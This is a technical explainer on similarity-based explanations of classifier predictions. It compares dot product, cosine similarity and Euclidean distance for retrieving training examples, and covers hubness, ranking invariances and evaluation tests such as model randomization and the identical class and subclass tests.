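# Cosine similarity, dot product and Euclidean distance for retrieving training examples that explain a prediction

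## Explaining a prediction by showing similar training examples

A similarity-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's prediction by showing training examples that resemble the input. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, labels a new photo "cat". The user sees the label beside the training photo that scored as most similar, which also shows a cat. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) words the reason for such a label in the model's voice, as "similar images I saw in the past were also cat". The study compared fourteen ways of measuring similarity, and the choice of measure determines which training photo the user sees.

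In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 1.2 million photos in 1,000 categories. For each of five test photos, they showed the six training photos whose representations inside the network were closest to that of the test photo. The retrieved dogs and elephants appeared in a variety of poses, and their pixels were generally not close to those of the test photo.

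### The procedure

The method needs a trained model, its training set and a query, which is the test input whose prediction the user wants explained.

1. Turn the query into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and do the same for every training example.
2. Compute a relevance score for the query paired with each training example. The score is a single number, and a higher one means a more relevant example.
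3. Sort the training examples by score.
4. Show the user the top example, or the top few, with their labels.

Hanawa and colleagues define a score R between two labelled examples and retrieve the training example z with the largest R(query, z). The query is given the label the model predicted, since its true label is unknown. Some scores use only the inputs. With scores that also use labels, a wrong prediction leads to a search for examples that support the wrong answer, as it should when the goal is to explain that prediction.

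### What a network computes along the way

A colour photo of 100 by 100 pixels enters a model as 30,000 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value (Hanada, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). These numbers are the raw input. A neural network transforms them in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls a network "deep" only if it has more than one. The numbers that a hidden layer produces for one input are its activations. Written as a vector, they are the network's representation of that input at that layer. Some classifiers have no hidden layers, and so no hidden representation to compare. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021)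 starts with such a model, which computes its output from the input in a single step of weighted sums.

The output layer uses the values of the last hidden layer to compute one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. If a photo gets logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

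The usual measure of error for training a classifier is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. For the photo above, the loss is 0.17 if the label is cat and 2.17 if the label is dog. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the training set. The loss gradient of one example has one number for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss on that example would rise if the parameter increased slightly. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) derives a short formula for the gradient at the output layer: the prediction minus the label, times the input to that layer. With the label cat, the differences are about −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, and each one multiplies the whole last-hidden-layer vector. A loss gradient therefore depends on both how the network represents an example and how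 far off its prediction was.

### Two separate choices

The procedure doesn't specify what the vectors in step 1 hold or how to score a pair of them in step 2. The choice of what they hold greatly changes even how many numbers they contain. In the 2012 photo network, the raw input has 150,528 numbers and the last hidden layer has 4,096. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, joining the activations of every hidden layer into one all-layer representation gives about 658,000 numbers, of which less than one per cent come from the last hidden layer. A loss gradient has 60 million numbers.

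There are three common scores. The dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results, so long vectors tend to get large scores. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors, and it is negated so that the nearest example ranks first. All three came into use for purposes other than explaining predictions. According to Hanawa and colleagues, Euclidean distance is typical of nearest-neighbour methods, cosine similarity is common in language processing, and the dot product comes from kernel methods such as support vector machines.

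Each score can be used with any of the vectors. Hanawa and colleagues tested all nine combinations in the first three rows of the table below, but only the dot product and cosine similarity in the fourth. Each cell describes the training examples that the combination ranks highest.

| What the vectors hold | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Overlapping pixel values, bright photos favoured | Same pattern of pixel values, whatever the overall brightness | Smallest pixel-by-pixel differences |
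| Last hidden layer | Shared final features, strong activations favoured | Same mix of final features, whatever their strength | Same final features at the same strength |
| All hidden layers | Shared activations anywhere in the network, strong ones favoured | Same mix of activations across the network | Same activations at the same strength across the network |
| Loss gradient | Grad-Dot: a training step on one example lowers the loss on the other, large gradients favoured | Grad-Cos: both examples push the parameters in the same direction, whatever the force | Not tested |

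A language model computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a passage has many vectors, and there are different ways to merge them. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on tracing model behaviour back to training data, uses several baselines, which are simple methods that a new one has to beat. One averages the final layer's vectors over all tokens. Another takes the cosine similarity of a classifier's last-hidden-layer features, which is the middle cell of the table's second row.

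### Three claims that the same photo could support

What a user can conclude from the retrieved cat photo depends on how the software found it. If the software compared raw pixels, the user can conclude only that the two photos look alike, because the search didn't use the model. It would return the same photo for a different classifier, or even an untrained one. The same is true of a search that uses some other model's representations. *STRIDE* also includes a baseline of this kind, a small separate text encoder named GTE. Such an encoder may find passages that any reader would accept as similar, but it uses no information from the model whose prediction is being explained.

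Comparing the model's own representations supports the stronger claim that the model represents the two inputs alike. At least at the last hidden layer, this similarity constrains the prediction. The output layer computes the class scores from that layer alone, so two inputs with identical vectors there must receive identical scores, and two inputs a small Euclidean distance apart must receive nearly identical ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues made this kind of claim when they wrote that the higher levels of their network "consider" nearby photos to be similar. But the claim is only about the trained network. The same search would work on photos taken after training ended, and a high score would mean the same thing, even though those photos cannot have shaped the network.

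The third claim, "this example caused the prediction", means that training without the example would have led to a different prediction, or at least a less confident one. To test this, one can remove the example, retrain the model and run the query again, or estimate the result of doing so. Similarity can be a poor guide to that result. If the training set holds a hundred nearly identical photos of one cat, each may have a very high similarity score for a new photo of that cat, but removing any one of them would change almost nothing because the other ninety-nine remain.

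Retrieving similar training examples shows that the network represents them and the query alike, but does not establish that they caused the prediction. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training examples in the network's representation look like a 6 but are labelled 0, and Keane and Kenny conclude that the network errs because the query looks like these cases. This diagnosis is plausible and useful, since it points to labels that somebody can correct. Testing whether the bad labels caused the error would require retraining the network without the mislabelled examples.

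The word "because" in the cat sentence encourages the same inference, and users seem receptive to it. Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 report by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey in which people shown similar cases had more confidence in a model's predictions than people shown the features that contributed to them. Higher confidence is desirable only if the retrieved case is related to the prediction in the way the user assumes.

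### From pneumonia records to language models

The practice grew out of case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by looking up the known solutions to similar past ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, divides it into methods that use nearest neighbours and methods that use prototypes, and traces the k-nearest-neighbours classifier back to 1951. That classifier finds the k training examples closest to the query and predicts the label by a vote among theirs, so the retrieved examples fully explain the prediction. A neural network, by contrast, computes its answer from its parameters, and a separate system has to retrieve any neighbours.

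Keane and Kenny date the first such pairings to 1999, when two groups developed the idea independently. Shin and Park compared input features, weighting each by its importance to the network. One of their measures of importance was the average change in the prediction across the training set when a feature was set to zero. Caruana and colleagues used a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They computed the Euclidean distance between a patient's hidden-layer activations and those of every training case, then offered the closest case as the explanation. Their paper reported no detailed results or user trials. Krizhevsky and colleagues also combined hidden-layer activations with Euclidean distance thirteen years later, for photos. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) searched for neighbours at every hidden layer instead of one.

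There was still little evidence that these explanations helped anyone. Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results and found 21 distinct systems of this kind, but fewer than five papers with adequate user tests. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) had already warned that people who are simply given the nearest neighbour may not see why it is relevant.

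Developers of language models still use this method, but the amount of training text forces compromises. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs designed to let users trace its outputs to input words, human-readable concepts and training text. To make the training text searchable, the team cut it into about 11 billion chunks, with target lengths of 150 tokens for web text and 256 for mathematics and code. A separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turned each chunk into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The team scaled all vectors to length one, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity. At full precision the vectors would fill about 45 terabytes, so the team compressed each one from 4,096 bytes to 64 and searched only a small part of the index for each query. When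 they tested the search with 1,000 chunks taken from the index, it returned the chunk's own entry in the top ten results 96.8% of the time.

After Steerling-8B generates text, the software splits it into chunks, runs each chunk through the model and averages the internal vectors over the chunk's tokens. These averages are in a different space from the Qwen vectors, so a small additional network, trained for this purpose, maps them into the Qwen space before the search. The 96.8% figure does not test this mapping, because the test queries were already in the index.

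Madsen and colleagues caution, under the heading "Similarity not causation", that they do not estimate what would happen if a chunk were missing from training, because the calculation that classical methods need is intractable at this size. They describe the retrieval as a "scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They are right to read the result this way, but they open the same passage by asking which training examples are "most influential", which similarity cannot determine.

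Even the second claim deserves somewhat less weight here. The paper's definition calls for similarity under the model's own encoder and warns against "an externally imposed metric". The system's query starts from Steerling-8B's representation, but the search compares it with Qwen's representations of the training chunks and never uses Steerling-8B's representations of them.

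## How the three scores rank the same examples

Steerling-8B's developers scaled their vectors to length one, which makes all three scores rank the training examples in the same order. Without this scaling, the dot product, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can each put a different training example first, even when they compare the same vectors. The rankings differ only because the scores treat the length of a training vector differently.

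### Definitions and ranking formulas

Let q be the query's vector, b the vector of a training example and θ the angle between them. The norm of b, ‖b‖, is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The three relevance scores are:

- the dot product, q·b = q₁b₁ + q₂b₂ + …, which equals ‖q‖ ‖b‖ cos θ
- cosine similarity, q·b / (‖q‖ ‖b‖), which equals cos θ and lies between −1 and 1
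- the negated squared Euclidean distance, −‖q − b‖²

Squaring the distance does not change the ranking, because a larger distance always has a larger square. Hanawa and colleagues also use the squared form.

An explanation needs only the order of the training examples, so any term that is the same for all of them can be dropped. The query's norm is such a term. Without it, cosine similarity becomes q·b / ‖b‖. The squared distance expands to

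‖q − b‖² = ‖q‖² − 2 q·b + ‖b‖²

Dropping ‖q‖² from the expansion of the squared Euclidean distance ‖q − b‖² and dividing the rest by −2, so that higher is better, leaves q·b − ½‖b‖². *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures* (Ram and Gray, 2012) used identities like this to argue that searching by dot product, also called inner product, is a different problem from searching by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, which researchers had already studied at length.

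| Score | Ranking formula | Effect of lengthening b, for angles below 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | q·b | Rises in proportion to the norm |
| Cosine similarity | q·b / ‖b‖ | None |
| Euclidean distance | q·b − ½‖b‖² | Rises until ‖b‖ = ‖q‖ cos θ, then falls |

The last row follows from writing q·b as ‖q‖ ‖b‖ cos θ. If the direction of b is fixed, the squared Euclidean distance is a parabola in ‖b‖ with its minimum at ‖q‖ cos θ, where b is closest to q. When θ is above 90°, the dot product is negative, and a longer b ranks lower under both the dot product and Euclidean distance.

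### One query, three winners

The three scores can rank the same examples differently even in two dimensions. An example uses the query q = (2, 1), whose norm is about 2.24, and three training vectors.

| Training vector | Norm | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 2) | 4.47 | 10 | **1.00** | 5 |
| B = (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 4.5 | 0.976 | **0.25** |
| C = (6, −1) | 6.08 | **11** | 0.809 | 20 |

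A has the same mix of features as the query, at twice the strength. B is almost identical to the query. C has a large first coordinate, but its second coordinate has the opposite sign from the query's. The dot product ranks them C, A, B, cosine similarity ranks them A, B, C, and Euclidean distance ranks them B, A, C. A user would see a different training example ranked first under each score, although the network and its representations are the same.

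C ranks first by dot product only because its vector is long. Its angle to the query is about 36°, compared with 0° for A and 13° for B, and it ranks last by both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.

### When the three orders coincide

If every training vector has the same norm k, the three ranking formulas become q·b, q·b / k and q·b − ½k². Dividing by a positive constant or subtracting a constant doesn't change the order, so all three scores rank the examples identically, including ties, whatever the query's norm. If A, B and C are scaled to length one, every score ranks them A, B, C, which is the cosine order.

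Search engineers also use software built for one score to rank by another. *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings* (2026) describes how to get the dot-product ranking from a Euclidean search by adding one coordinate to every vector. Let M be at least as large as the largest training-vector norm. Each training vector b gets the extra coordinate √(M² − ‖b‖²), which brings its norm to exactly M, and the query gets a zero, which leaves every dot product unchanged. Because the training vectors now have equal norms, the Euclidean order of the extended vectors is the dot-product order of the original ones. With M² = 37, the squared distances for A, B and C become 22, 33 and 20, so C is now the nearest. The monograph *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) does the reverse by appending ‖b‖² to each training vector and −½ to the query. Ranking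 by the dot product of the extended vectors then gives the Euclidean order of the original ones.

If the query is long enough, Euclidean distance and the dot product pick the same training example, a relation that *Maximum Inner Product is Query-Scaled Nearest Neighbor* (2025) states in its title. Multiplying the query by t changes the Euclidean formula to t(q·b) − ½‖b‖², and the first term dominates when t is large. In the example, B is nearest until t reaches about 1.43, A is nearest from there until t reaches 8.5, and C is nearest after that. Multiplying the query by a positive t doesn't change the order under the dot product or cosine similarity. So under Euclidean distance, two queries with the same mix of features can retrieve different training examples just because the network responded more strongly to one of them.

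### A long vector at a modest angle

Under the dot product, a training vector b₂ outranks b₁ whenever ‖b₂‖ cos θ₂ is larger than ‖b₁‖ cos θ₁. No cosine exceeds 1, so b₂ is certain to win, whatever the direction of b₁, if

‖b₁‖ < ‖b₂‖ cos θ₂

Hanawa and colleagues derived this condition to explain why Grad-Dot and other scores built on the dot product often retrieved unsuitable examples. For C, the right-hand side is 6.08 × 0.809, or about 4.92. This exceeds A's norm of 4.47, so C ranks above A even though A points in exactly the query's direction. Even a vector at 84° to the query, where the cosine is about 0.1, ranks above a perfectly aligned one if it is more than about ten times as long.

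The dot product can rank other examples above an exact copy of the query. If the training set contained (2, 1) itself, its dot product with the query would be 5, which is higher than B's but not A's or C's. Ram and Gray point out that the dot product therefore lacks a basic property of most similarity measures, that nothing is more similar to an object than the object itself. This is a problem for explanations, because the software could show the user a different photo even when the query photo was in the training set.

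The defect becomes rarer in high dimensions under some conditions. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* states a theorem that if all coordinates of all the training vectors are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, the probability that a vector is its own best match by dot product approaches 1 as the number of coordinates grows. This happens because the dot product of a vector with itself adds up squares, which are never negative, while its dot product with an unrelated vector adds up positive and negative terms that largely cancel. With 1,000 coordinates of variance 1, the first sum is about 1,000 and the second is typically within about 30 of zero.

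Neural networks rarely meet those conditions. The coordinates of a hidden layer depend on one another, and if the layer replaces negative values with zero, their mean is positive unless every activation is zero. Loss gradients fit the conditions even less well, because their norms vary with how wrong the model was on each example. The theorem's conditions also make all the norms nearly equal in relative terms, and the three scores hardly differ when that is true.

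### A vector at the origin

Euclidean distance has the opposite weakness. Consider a training example whose vector is all zeros. Its ranking formula gives 0, so it outranks every b for which q·b − ½‖b‖² is negative. Substituting ‖q‖ ‖b‖ cos θ for q·b and dividing by ‖b‖ turns this into

‖b‖ > 2‖q‖ cos θ

For C the limit is about 3.62, well below its norm of 6.08, so a zero vector would rank above it by Euclidean distance. A's norm equals its limit, so A is as far from the query as the origin is, even though it points in the same direction as the query. The limit falls quickly as the angle to the query grows. At 60°, a training vector even slightly longer than the query is farther from the query than the origin is, and at 90° or more this is true of every nonzero vector.

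The zero vector shares no features with the query, and its cosine similarity is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Euclidean distance can still rank it first, but only because its distance from the query is no more than the query's own length. Short vectors have much of the same advantage.

Neither condition affects cosine similarity, but it ignores the norm, so it can't distinguish vectors that differ only in length. A and an exact copy of the query both score 1.00, as does (0.002, 0.001), a vector so short that its direction could be mostly noise. If the strength of an activation carries information about the input, cosine similarity discards that information.

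### How a few examples come to answer every query

A hub, a training example that the search returns for many unrelated queries, does more harm than a single odd retrieval. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) identifies hubs by counting how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. Every list has k places, so the average count is always k, and hubs displace other examples, some of which appear in few lists or none.

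The likely hubs are the vectors that score best on average across the queries. Suppose the queries have mean m. The average dot product of b with a query is m·b, which is largest for long vectors that point roughly towards m. The average squared distance from b to a query is ‖b − m‖² plus a constant for the spread of the queries, so it is smallest for vectors near m. For cosine similarity, the likely hubs are the vectors whose direction is closest to the queries' average direction. For this reason, *NeighborRetr* (2025), a paper on matching different kinds of data, such as images and text, measures a sample's centrality by its average cosine similarity to a stored set of other samples.

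The dot product favours long vectors. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2019) measured the strength of this effect in *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search*. They took four collections of between 137,000 and 5 million vectors, from music recommendation, word representations and images, and found the ten vectors with the largest dot products for each of 1,000 queries. The longest 5% of the vectors filled between 87.5% and 100% of these top-ten places.

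Small differences in norm were enough to cause this. In the music collection, the vector at the 95th percentile was only 1.16 times as long as the median one. Liu and colleagues calculated that a vector with this advantage in length scores higher in 56% of single comparisons between random vectors, counting only cases where both scores are positive. They attribute the rest of the effect to the size of the collection. To rank first, a vector of modest norm has to outscore every longer one, and they multiply the probabilities of doing so, each below one half.

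That product exaggerates the effect, because the comparisons all involve the same vector and so are not independent. For eleven random vectors of equal norm, it would give each a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming first, but by symmetry the true chance is 1 in 11. The conclusion still holds for another reason. If the scores follow a bell curve whose width is proportional to the norm, a vector 16% longer than the rest passes a cutoff of two standard deviations about twice as often as they do, and a cutoff of four about nine times as often. The cutoff for the top ten rises as the collection grows. Liu and colleagues confirmed the trend by drawing random samples of different sizes from ImageNet, one of the four collections. The longest 5% took a greater share in bigger samples, although the spread of norms was the same.

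Even a ninefold advantage would give the longest 5% of vectors only about a third of the places, compared with the 89.5% they take in the music collection. Many of the long vectors in that collection probably also point in a direction that the queries share.

Such hubs have turned up in explanations too. In *Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing*, Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) built a system that finds the grammatical links between words in a sentence and justifies each link by showing similar links from its training data. They searched 204,585 training links for the ten most similar to each of 25,148 test links. If the results were spread evenly, each training link would appear about 1.2 times.

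| How the model was trained | Score | Appearances of the most frequent training link |
|---|---|---|
| With ordinary output weights | Dot product | 19,407 |
| With ordinary output weights | Cosine similarity | 82 |
| By comparison with training links | Dot product | 22,493 |
| By comparison with training links | Cosine similarity | 34 |

With the dot product, a link from a sentence beginning "Please find" was in the top ten for 77% of the queries. It came first for a link inside the name "Jennifer M. Anderson" and for one inside the phrase "after all". Ouchi and colleagues expect users who keep seeing the same example to doubt the system. The models for the two scores were trained separately, so the choice of score may not explain the whole gap, but it is almost certainly the main cause of a drop from thousands of appearances to dozens. The problem did not show up in prediction accuracy,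 where the two systems trained by comparison were within 0.1 percentage points of each other on the same English data. Hanawa and colleagues found similar hubs among loss gradients, where a few training photos with very large gradients came up repeatedly for queries of different classes.

Hubs also form under Euclidean distance, even when no vector is unusually long. Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among another point's five nearest neighbours. With three coordinates, a point's count was almost unrelated to its position. With 100 coordinates drawn from a normal distribution, the rank correlation between the count and the distance from the mean was −0.87, so points closer to the mean tended to have higher counts.

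This is the origin condition again, with the centre of the data in place of the origin. In a normal distribution with 100 coordinates of variance 1, a typical point is about 10 from the centre, and two typical points are about 14.1 apart because their directions are nearly perpendicular. A point only 8 from the centre is about 12.8 from a typical query. That difference of 1.3 is small relative to the distances, but the distances vary so little that it moves the point into many more lists. Radovanović and colleagues proved that for normal data the difference grows with the number of coordinates, when the points compared are equally unusual in each case.

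*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) calls hubs that arise purely in this way "nuisance hubs", because they may not be meaningfully close to their neighbours. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) likewise traces hubs to the centre of the data, citing a proposition that, of two points, the one nearer the mean is more likely to be closer to a random query.

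Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the number of coordinates and how unevenly the places were distributed. The correlation was stronger, at 0.80, for intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many coordinates the data needs after allowing for dependence among them. Hubs usually lay near the centre of a cluster rather than the centre of the whole dataset. This is somewhat better for explanations, because a hub would at least be similar to the examples around it, such as a cat in a cluster of cats. The cause of hubs is still disputed. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) cites an argument that high dimension does not produce hubs by itself, and that sharp changes in the density of the data can. If so, compressing the vectors to fewer coordinates may not get rid of hubs.

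Cosine similarity scales every vector to length one, which removes hubs caused by length but not those caused by direction. In the experiments with random points, it avoided hubs for normally distributed data, whose directions spread evenly around the origin, but not for coordinates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Those vectors all lie on the same side of the origin, so they have a common average direction, and some are closer to it than others. Vectors from hidden layers that output no negative values have the same property. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a vector near the centre remains the nearest neighbour of almost every point after normalisation. These conditions become harder to meet as the collection grows, and separate clusters also weaken the effect. The parsing experiment is consistent with this, since the 82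 appearances under cosine similarity were far fewer than under the dot product but still nearly seventy times the average.

### Changes that leave a ranking unchanged

Each score is unaffected by certain changes to the vectors. If we know which ones, we can tell whether a preprocessing step can alter the examples a user sees.

| Change | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
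| Rotate all vectors, query included | Same order | Same order | Same order |
| Multiply all vectors, query included, by one positive number | Same order | Same order | Same order |
| Multiply only the query by a positive number | Same order | Same order | Can change |
| Multiply single training vectors by positive numbers | Can change | Same order | Can change |
| Subtract the same vector from all, query included | Can change | Can change | Same order |

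Cosine similarity, dot product and Euclidean distance depend only on lengths and angles, which a rotation preserves. The scores are therefore the same whether one unit of a network responds to fur and another to whiskers, or each unit responds to a rotated mixture of both.

Changing the length of one example's vector can change its rank by dot product or Euclidean distance, but not by cosine similarity. If B becomes ten times as long, (20, 5), its cosine similarity with the query is still 0.976. Its dot product rises from 4.5 to 45, which moves it from last place to first. Its squared distance grows from 0.25 to 340, so it drops from first place to last in the distance ranking.

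Shifting all the vectors by the same amount doesn't change Euclidean distances, because the shift cancels in q − b. It can change the other two rankings, because dot product and cosine similarity depend on lengths and angles measured from the origin. A common shift is to subtract the mean of the training vectors, here (4, 0.5). The query becomes (−2, 0.5), and A, B and C become (0, 1.5), (−2, 0) and (2, −1.5). Their dot products with the query are now 0.75, 4 and −4.75, and their cosine similarities are 0.24, 0.97 and −0.92. All three scores now give the order B, A, C. C had the highest dot product before the shift but now has the lowest, because it points away from the query when both are measured from the mean.

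Stretching a single coordinate in every vector can alter any of the three rankings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that some training methods leave the scale of each coordinate arbitrary, which makes the cosine similarities arbitrary too.

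## Testing whether retrieved examples make sense

The formulas show which training examples each score will favour, but not whether those examples explain the prediction well. Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests as minimal requirements for a score. Failing any of them makes a score unsuitable, but passing all three does not rule out other faults. The model randomization test concerns faithfulness, or whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. The identical class and identical subclass tests concern plausibility, or whether the explanation convinces users.

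### The model randomization test

Some searches ignore the network, such as those that compare raw pixels. To detect them, Hanawa and colleagues borrowed a check that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018 for saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that matter to a prediction.

1. Take a trained network and a randomly initialised one.
2. For one query, compute the relevance score of every training example with each network.
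3. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 1 if both networks put the examples in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
4. Average the correlation over many queries. A low average is good.

Scores that compare raw inputs always get a correlation of 1.

For n examples without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an example's two ranks. Suppose the trained network ranks five photos A, B, C, D, E and the random network ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four photos move by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation is high even though the user would see A with one network and B with the other. The top example can also stay the same when the correlation is near zero, because in a list of 5,000 examples the first place has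 almost no effect on the correlation.

### The identical class and identical subclass tests

The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example has the label that the model predicted for the query. A failure produces an explanation such as "this is a cat because it resembles this dog". The success rate is the share of queries that pass. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) points out that a random ranking passes 1/C of the time if there are C equally common classes. A success rate of 25% is therefore chance level with four classes but well above chance with ten.

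When the model mislabels a cat as a dog, the top example has to be a dog to pass.

The identical subclass test needs a new model:

1. Assign each original class at random to one of two merged classes.
2. Train the model on the merged labels only.
3. Select test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
4. Check whether the top training example has the same original class as the query.

If cats and frogs are merged into one class, retrieving a frog for a cat query counts as a failure, even though both carry the label the model predicted. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that some users would accept a frog as a reason for calling a cat an animal, but argue that users have different taxonomies in mind and only an example from the same subclass will satisfy all of them. They merged classes at random so that no score could benefit from suiting a particular taxonomy.

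Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) included all three tests in their software toolkit, *quanda*, and also let users choose the groups. In their demonstration, they merged the cat categories of an image dataset into one class and the dog categories into another. These groups are closer to the categories real classifiers use, but they make the test harder because two breeds of cat look more alike than a cat and a frog.

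Chance levels matter even more in this test. With ten original classes split evenly between two merged classes, a search that always finds the right merged class and picks at random within it passes 20% of the time. With four original classes, it passes 50% of the time. Hanawa and colleagues summarise their results with averages over several datasets, which hide this difference.

Both tests also have stricter versions, in which all of the top ten examples must have the right class or subclass. For a small network trained on photos, cosine similarity on the last hidden layer passed the ordinary class test for 78% of queries and the top-ten version for 33%. If each of the ten examples independently had a 78% chance of being right, only 8% of queries would pass the top-ten version. The successes must therefore cluster on certain queries, probably those that lie well inside their class.

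### Datasets and models

Hanawa and colleagues used two image datasets, two text datasets and two datasets of numerical measurements.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training examples | Models and their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 5,500 | Convolutional network 98%, logistic regression 92% |
| CIFAR10 | Small photos of animals and vehicles | 10 | 5,000 | MobileNetV2 89%, convolutional network 72%, logistic regression 35% |
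| TREC | Types of question | 6 | 2,726 | Bi-LSTM 86%, logistic regression 81% |
| AGNews | Topics of news articles | 4 | 6,000 | Bi-LSTM 80%, logistic regression 80% |
| Vehicle | Vehicle types, from 18 measurements | 4 | 423 | Three-layer network 77%, logistic regression 77% |
| Segment | Image content such as sky or window, from 19 measurements | 7 | 924 | Three-layer network 98%, logistic regression 97% |

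Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so only seven of the thirteen pairings of dataset and model can test hidden-layer representations. Hanawa and colleagues ran ten trials for each pairing. In each trial, they trained a model on a random subset of the training data, drew 500 test inputs and scored every training example in the subset against each test input.

The models were small even for 2020. MobileNetV2 has 2.2 million parameters, and the other networks have between about 1,000 and 27,000. Steerling-8B, the language model with searchable training text, is more than 3,000 times the size of MobileNetV2. The tests don't depend on model size, but the success rates may.

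For CIFAR10, unlike the other datasets, Hanawa and colleagues first pre-trained the networks on the full training set, because networks trained on 5,000 photos alone did poorly. The search therefore covered only a tenth of the photos used to train the networks.

### How low a correlation counts as a pass

The model randomization test requires "a small rank correlation", but its definition gives no threshold. In their results, Hanawa and colleagues fail any score whose correlation exceeded 0.7 on at least one dataset. This cut-off separates scores with fairly similar correlations. On Segment, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance had correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 when computed on the all-layer representation, and both failed. Computed on the last hidden layer, they had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, and both passed. The 0.62 has a standard deviation of 0.15 over the ten repetitions, so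 some individual runs probably exceeded 0.7.

In their full results, Hanawa and colleagues also mark which average correlations lie between −0.088 and 0.088, the 95% interval for a true correlation of zero. Euclidean distance on the last hidden layer falls within this interval for only three of the seven networks, whereas Grad-Cos does so for all thirteen pairings. But the interval is too strict as a pass mark, because a correlation of 0.15 may differ reliably from zero and still be far too low to suggest that a score doesn't depend on the model. The interval's width is also odd, since the rankings contain between 423 and 6,000 examples and ±0.088 is what 500 independent pairs would give. For 5,000 independent pairs it would be ±0.028.

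It makes more sense to report the correlation as a number, as Bareeva and colleagues do in their toolkit. By that measure, training strongly affects the results of comparing last hidden layers on the photo and news datasets, but affects them much less on Segment.

A moderate correlation is not always a fault, either. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimated the influence of training examples using networks with random parameters, then checked the estimates against models retrained on subsets of the data. Several gradient-based methods did better than chance on handwritten digits and on photos of cats and dogs, so an untrained network already captures some real relations between examples. If a trained network preserves those relations, its rankings will partly agree with the untrained network's, even when the score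 uses the model as it should. This doesn't justify a correlation of 1, but it makes a fixed cut-off hard to defend.

### Convincing examples need not be faithful

A search can pass both plausibility tests without using the model. When Hanawa and colleagues ran the subclass test on MNIST with a convolutional network, cosine similarity between raw pixels passed for 95% of queries, and cosine similarity between last hidden layers passed for 89%. The pixel search found good examples because digits of the same kind have similar pixels. The randomization test is meant to exclude similarity measures that ignore the model, so the three tests need to be used together.

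The three tests leave gaps even when used together. Passing the randomization test shows that a ranking changes with the model, but it could change for reasons unrelated to the prediction. For example, a ranking produced by a random number generator seeded with the network's parameters would pass. None of the three tests involves retraining without the retrieved examples. Yolcu and colleagues say the class and subclass tests measure how well a score captures similarity. They add two tests of practical use, which check whether a method finds training examples with deliberately wrong labels and whether it finds the examples that caused a network to rely on an artificial mark in the image.

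The class test can also miss hubs. A search that showed the same cat photo for every predicted cat and the same dog photo for every predicted dog would pass every time. Bareeva and colleagues include a measure that detects this, first proposed by Barshan and colleagues in 2020. It counts the distinct training examples in the top-k lists of all queries and divides by the largest possible number. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) contains a more direct check of faithfulness, called consistency. Inputs that share a nearest example should receive the same prediction, so a hub that comes up for both cats and dogs would fail.

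None of these tests accounts for how similar the top example is to the query. A search returns a top example even when nothing in the training set resembles the query. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) raises the question of what minimum similarity an explanation should have, and notes that degrees of similarity are hard to interpret. Cosine similarity at least has a fixed scale, but whether a value of 0.9 is unusually high may depend on the representation.

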